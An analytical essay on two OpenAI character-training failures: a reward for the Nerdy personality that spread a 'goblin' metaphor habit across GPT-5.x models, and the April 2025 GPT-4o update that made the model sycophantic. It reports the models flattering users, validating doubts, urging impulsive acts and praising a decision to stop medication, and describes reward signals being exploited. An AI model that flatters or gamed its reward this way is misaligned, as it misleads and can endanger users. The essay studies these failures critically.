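ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and OpenAI also trained its models with a reward for answers that suited the personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), that reward gave the models a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors.

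OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. Its text doesn't include the starting rate, so a rise of 175% could mean going from 1 response in 10,000 to fewer than 3.

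The increase after GPT-5.4, in March 2026, was larger. pants2, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a forum post that OpenAI's report links to, complained of seeing the word in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. OpenAI then looked at where the mentions came from. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. All other responses together made up 97.5% of the total and had 33.3% of the goblins, so the ratio of the two mention rates is

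$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

ChatGPT's Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as its other responses. If a million responses contained 3,000 mentions of goblins, there would be about 8 in every 100 Nerdy responses and 1 in every 1,000 others.

The playful system prompt might have explained this without any fault in training. To check, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both creature words and high scores. But OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it audited, so 76.2% could mean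 16 out of 21 or 762 out of 1,000.

### How the habit left its setting

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But it tracked samples over the course of training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Suppose the rate rises from 2 to 8 per 100 responses with the prompt, and from 2 to 8 per 10,000 without it. Both rates have quadrupled, but few users of the default personality would notice.

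The pattern is less even in the released models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality.

| Personality | Change in mentions | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

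These figures don't contradict the training samples, since they compare two finished models that different people used for different things. Still, the habit seems to have spread furthest into the personalities most like Nerdy, and a businesslike prompt may have been enough to suppress it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled test inspired by the case. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including saying "goblin", under each of 15 system prompts, then tested the 120 fine-tuned models under the other prompts. A behaviour generally spread further when the model's internal states under the training prompt were close to those with no added prompt. The distance between these two sets of states correlated with how well the behaviour stayed confined, at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama models trained under "You are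 a helpful assistant" said "goblin" in 60% of answers under that prompt and in 51% under the others.

A habit trained under a playful prompt doesn't necessarily spread much to other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit under a playful mentor prompt, the goblin rate was 62 points higher under that prompt than under the others. But earlier training could weaken this separation. Sycophancy trained under a specific prompt was normally 20.7 points more common under that prompt than elsewhere, but only 7.4 points more common if the model had already learned the goblin habit with no system prompt. ChatGPT's models go through many stages of training, so a habit that stays tied to one prompt in one stage may spread to others in the next.

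To confine a habit, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right]$$

Here f₀ is the model before training, f_θ the model in training, s₀ the default setting with no added prompt, and x a user's message. The penalty grows as the model's default answers move away from the original ones, but it doesn't restrict answers under the training prompt. With the penalty, Llama's goblin rate under the other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, and its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64%. The experiment used supervised training on deliberate goblin examples. OpenAI's problem was harder because nobody knew about the goblins until they had spread.

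### The feedback loop

OpenAI describes the growth of the habit as a loop of five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

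When reinforcement learning starts again, more of the answers contain goblins for the reward to favour.

OpenAI has evidence for most of this. The audit shows that the reward favoured the words, and the training samples show the words becoming more common. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The last step is more of an inference, because OpenAI reports no training run that left out only the creature examples. Roe and colleagues seldom saw supervised training amplify a trait, so the reward may have caused most of the growth, and the reused examples may have spread the habit to new settings and later models.

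Mentions rose with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which looks like runaway exaggeration. But OpenAI reports the rises from different starting points, so nobody can calculate the ratio between successive gains or tell whether the habit was beginning to level off.

### Playfulness and the tic

In Nerdy's published prompt, OpenAI asked for "playful use of language" and didn't mention creatures. Mentioning a goblin is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a reply playful. In Nerdy conversations, the goblin habit was overshoot in form, because the model used one stock metaphor in place of varied wit. In conversations with the default personality, it was also overshoot in range, because those users hadn't chosen Nerdy.

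A developer could measure playfulness separately from the verbal tic of mentioning creatures. They would count the creature words in a set of replies, then have an editor replace each creature with some other image and ask people to rate how playful the edited replies are.

OpenAI's report has word counts, which cover only the words that someone thought to count. It has no target for playfulness, no playfulness scores and no human ratings, so it can't show whether Nerdy had become too playful or only mentioned goblins too often. It also can't show whether the other personalities became more playful or only picked up the vocabulary.

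### What the fixes did

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring Nerdy removed the setting where the habit was most visible, but the habit was already in the next model's training data.

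OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added an instruction never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query (reprinted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). PC Gamer called this a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5, since the instruction covers only one product and doesn't change the model's weights.

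The next model won't show whether the Nerdy reward was the cause either, because filtering creature words out of the training data should make them rarer regardless. To test the explanation, OpenAI would have to remove the reward and leave the data unfiltered.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from just before OpenAI's explanation, offers some outside confirmation of the rise. It quotes Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, which had seen the rise in its own traffic, with no instruction suppressing it. But goblins hardly appeared in the post's own tests. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned one. Zero in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The questions were also poorly suited to detecting the habit, which was to mention goblins in conversations about something else. When asked for a favourite word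 beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did, the opposite of what the production figures would suggest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrawn it within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the aim was a default personality that felt "more intuitive and effective". The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users reported that it praised a decision to stop taking medication.

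The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Reward signals that are harmless individually can cause a problem together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, and an added signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the added signal has a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the developer adds a second signal with the same scores and the same weight, leaving the main reward with three fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. Testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem, because the candid answer wins when only one is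 added.

Results from offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to deploy a model tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI had written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic.

In A/B tests, which compare users given a new model with other users, people seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees as saying that users given the update were also more likely to return daily. Later research suggests why such approval is a poor safeguard. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study of 11 models, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which the models sided with people in personal dilemmas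 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more certain that they were right.

Only the expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", sensed a problem. Some said that this model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and launched the model, a decision it has since called wrong. Rating separately whether people liked a reply and whether its praise was deserved could have produced a measure of the problem to compare with the A/B results.

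The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version may also have been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing the April update with the March version would therefore have understated how far ChatGPT was from its target.

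### Who could see the signs

In both cases, people who read the responses noticed something wrong before any formal evaluation detected it. Some users noticed the goblin habit at least a year before OpenAI explained it, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

| Case and date | Sign | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Emails about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT | Altman and other OpenAI leaders |
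| GPT-4o, April, before launch | Responses that felt off | Expert testers |
| GPT-4o, 25–27 April | Absurd flattery | The public, then OpenAI |
| Goblins, by spring 2025 | Unexplained creatures in answers | Some users |
| Goblins, November 2025 | A 175% rise in "goblin" | OpenAI |
| Goblins, March 2026 | Goblins in almost every conversation | Some users |
| Goblins, March 2026 | Concentration in Nerdy | OpenAI |
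| Goblins, April 2026 | Creature metaphors in Codex | OpenAI's employees |
| Goblins, late April 2026 | The instruction in Codex's published code | The public |

Users could see the symptoms but couldn't tell how common they were or what caused them. OpenAI could determine both, but only after someone had suggested what to look for. Its A/B results for GPT-4o looked like success but were arguably another sign of overshoot.

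### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an opt-in trial phase for some launches.

Outsiders can see some of this. GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut flattering or overly agreeable responses by more than two-thirds in evaluations, according to Felesteen's *إنهاء سلوك "المجاملة المفرطة".. خطوة لإعادة ضبط "تشات جي بي تي*. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI introduced new evaluation sets and compared the default model of 15 August with the one launched on 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the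 behaviour it wanted. Judge models graded the responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, which found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over long conversations.

Many users disliked the correction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that they called GPT-5 neutered and complained that it had forgotten their rapport, and that OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Users had complained that ChatGPT had too much personality in April and too little in August. A developer can learn from complaints that there is a problem, but not how much personality the model should have, and no single default will suit every user.

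A correction can have side effects. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, to make it briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model OpenAI had used in August. Its scores on OpenAI's health benchmarks also fell.

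| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The standard error on MentalHealthBench was about 0.97 points for the new version. If it was similar for the old one and the two measurements are independent, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 points, so the fall is probably real but may be small. These results don't prove that cutting flattery caused the errors, because the update also changed response length and possibly other things. OpenAI also published no comparison of how much each version flatters, so readers can't tell how much flattery the update removed.

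### What a company's own account can establish

Only OpenAI could have supplied some of the evidence in these accounts, such as the number of goblin mentions by personality across all of ChatGPT and the scores that the Nerdy reward gave. OpenAI's admissions that it had no sycophancy test and that it launched despite the testers' doubts also deserve some trust, because they embarrass the company and it had no obvious reason to invent them.

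OpenAI's explanations of the causes are weaker evidence. It calls its analysis of the GPT-4o update an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects other explanations from staff. One model designer said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and the head of model behaviour said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. These explanations can all be true. To find out how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have to rebuild the update several times, leaving out one change each time, and it has published no such comparison.

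A company also chooses how much to disclose. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account still omits details. In it, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy before launch. OpenAI and the newspaper may differ only over what counts as flagging. But if the team had identified the problem, the failure was more in deciding how to respond than in detecting it. The newspaper's account has weaknesses too, since it relies partly on anonymous employees recalling events from months earlier.

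Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes, had not arranged independent verification of them, and had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide whether to release a model. In October 2026, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed features that make ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal test results.

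Two published cases can't show how often character training overshoots, because companies don't notice every failure and write up only some of those they do. "Goblin" is a rare word, so even a modest rise in its use is easy to notice. If a warm assistant had started saying "that makes sense" twice as often, the change would have affected far more conversations and might still be unnoticed.
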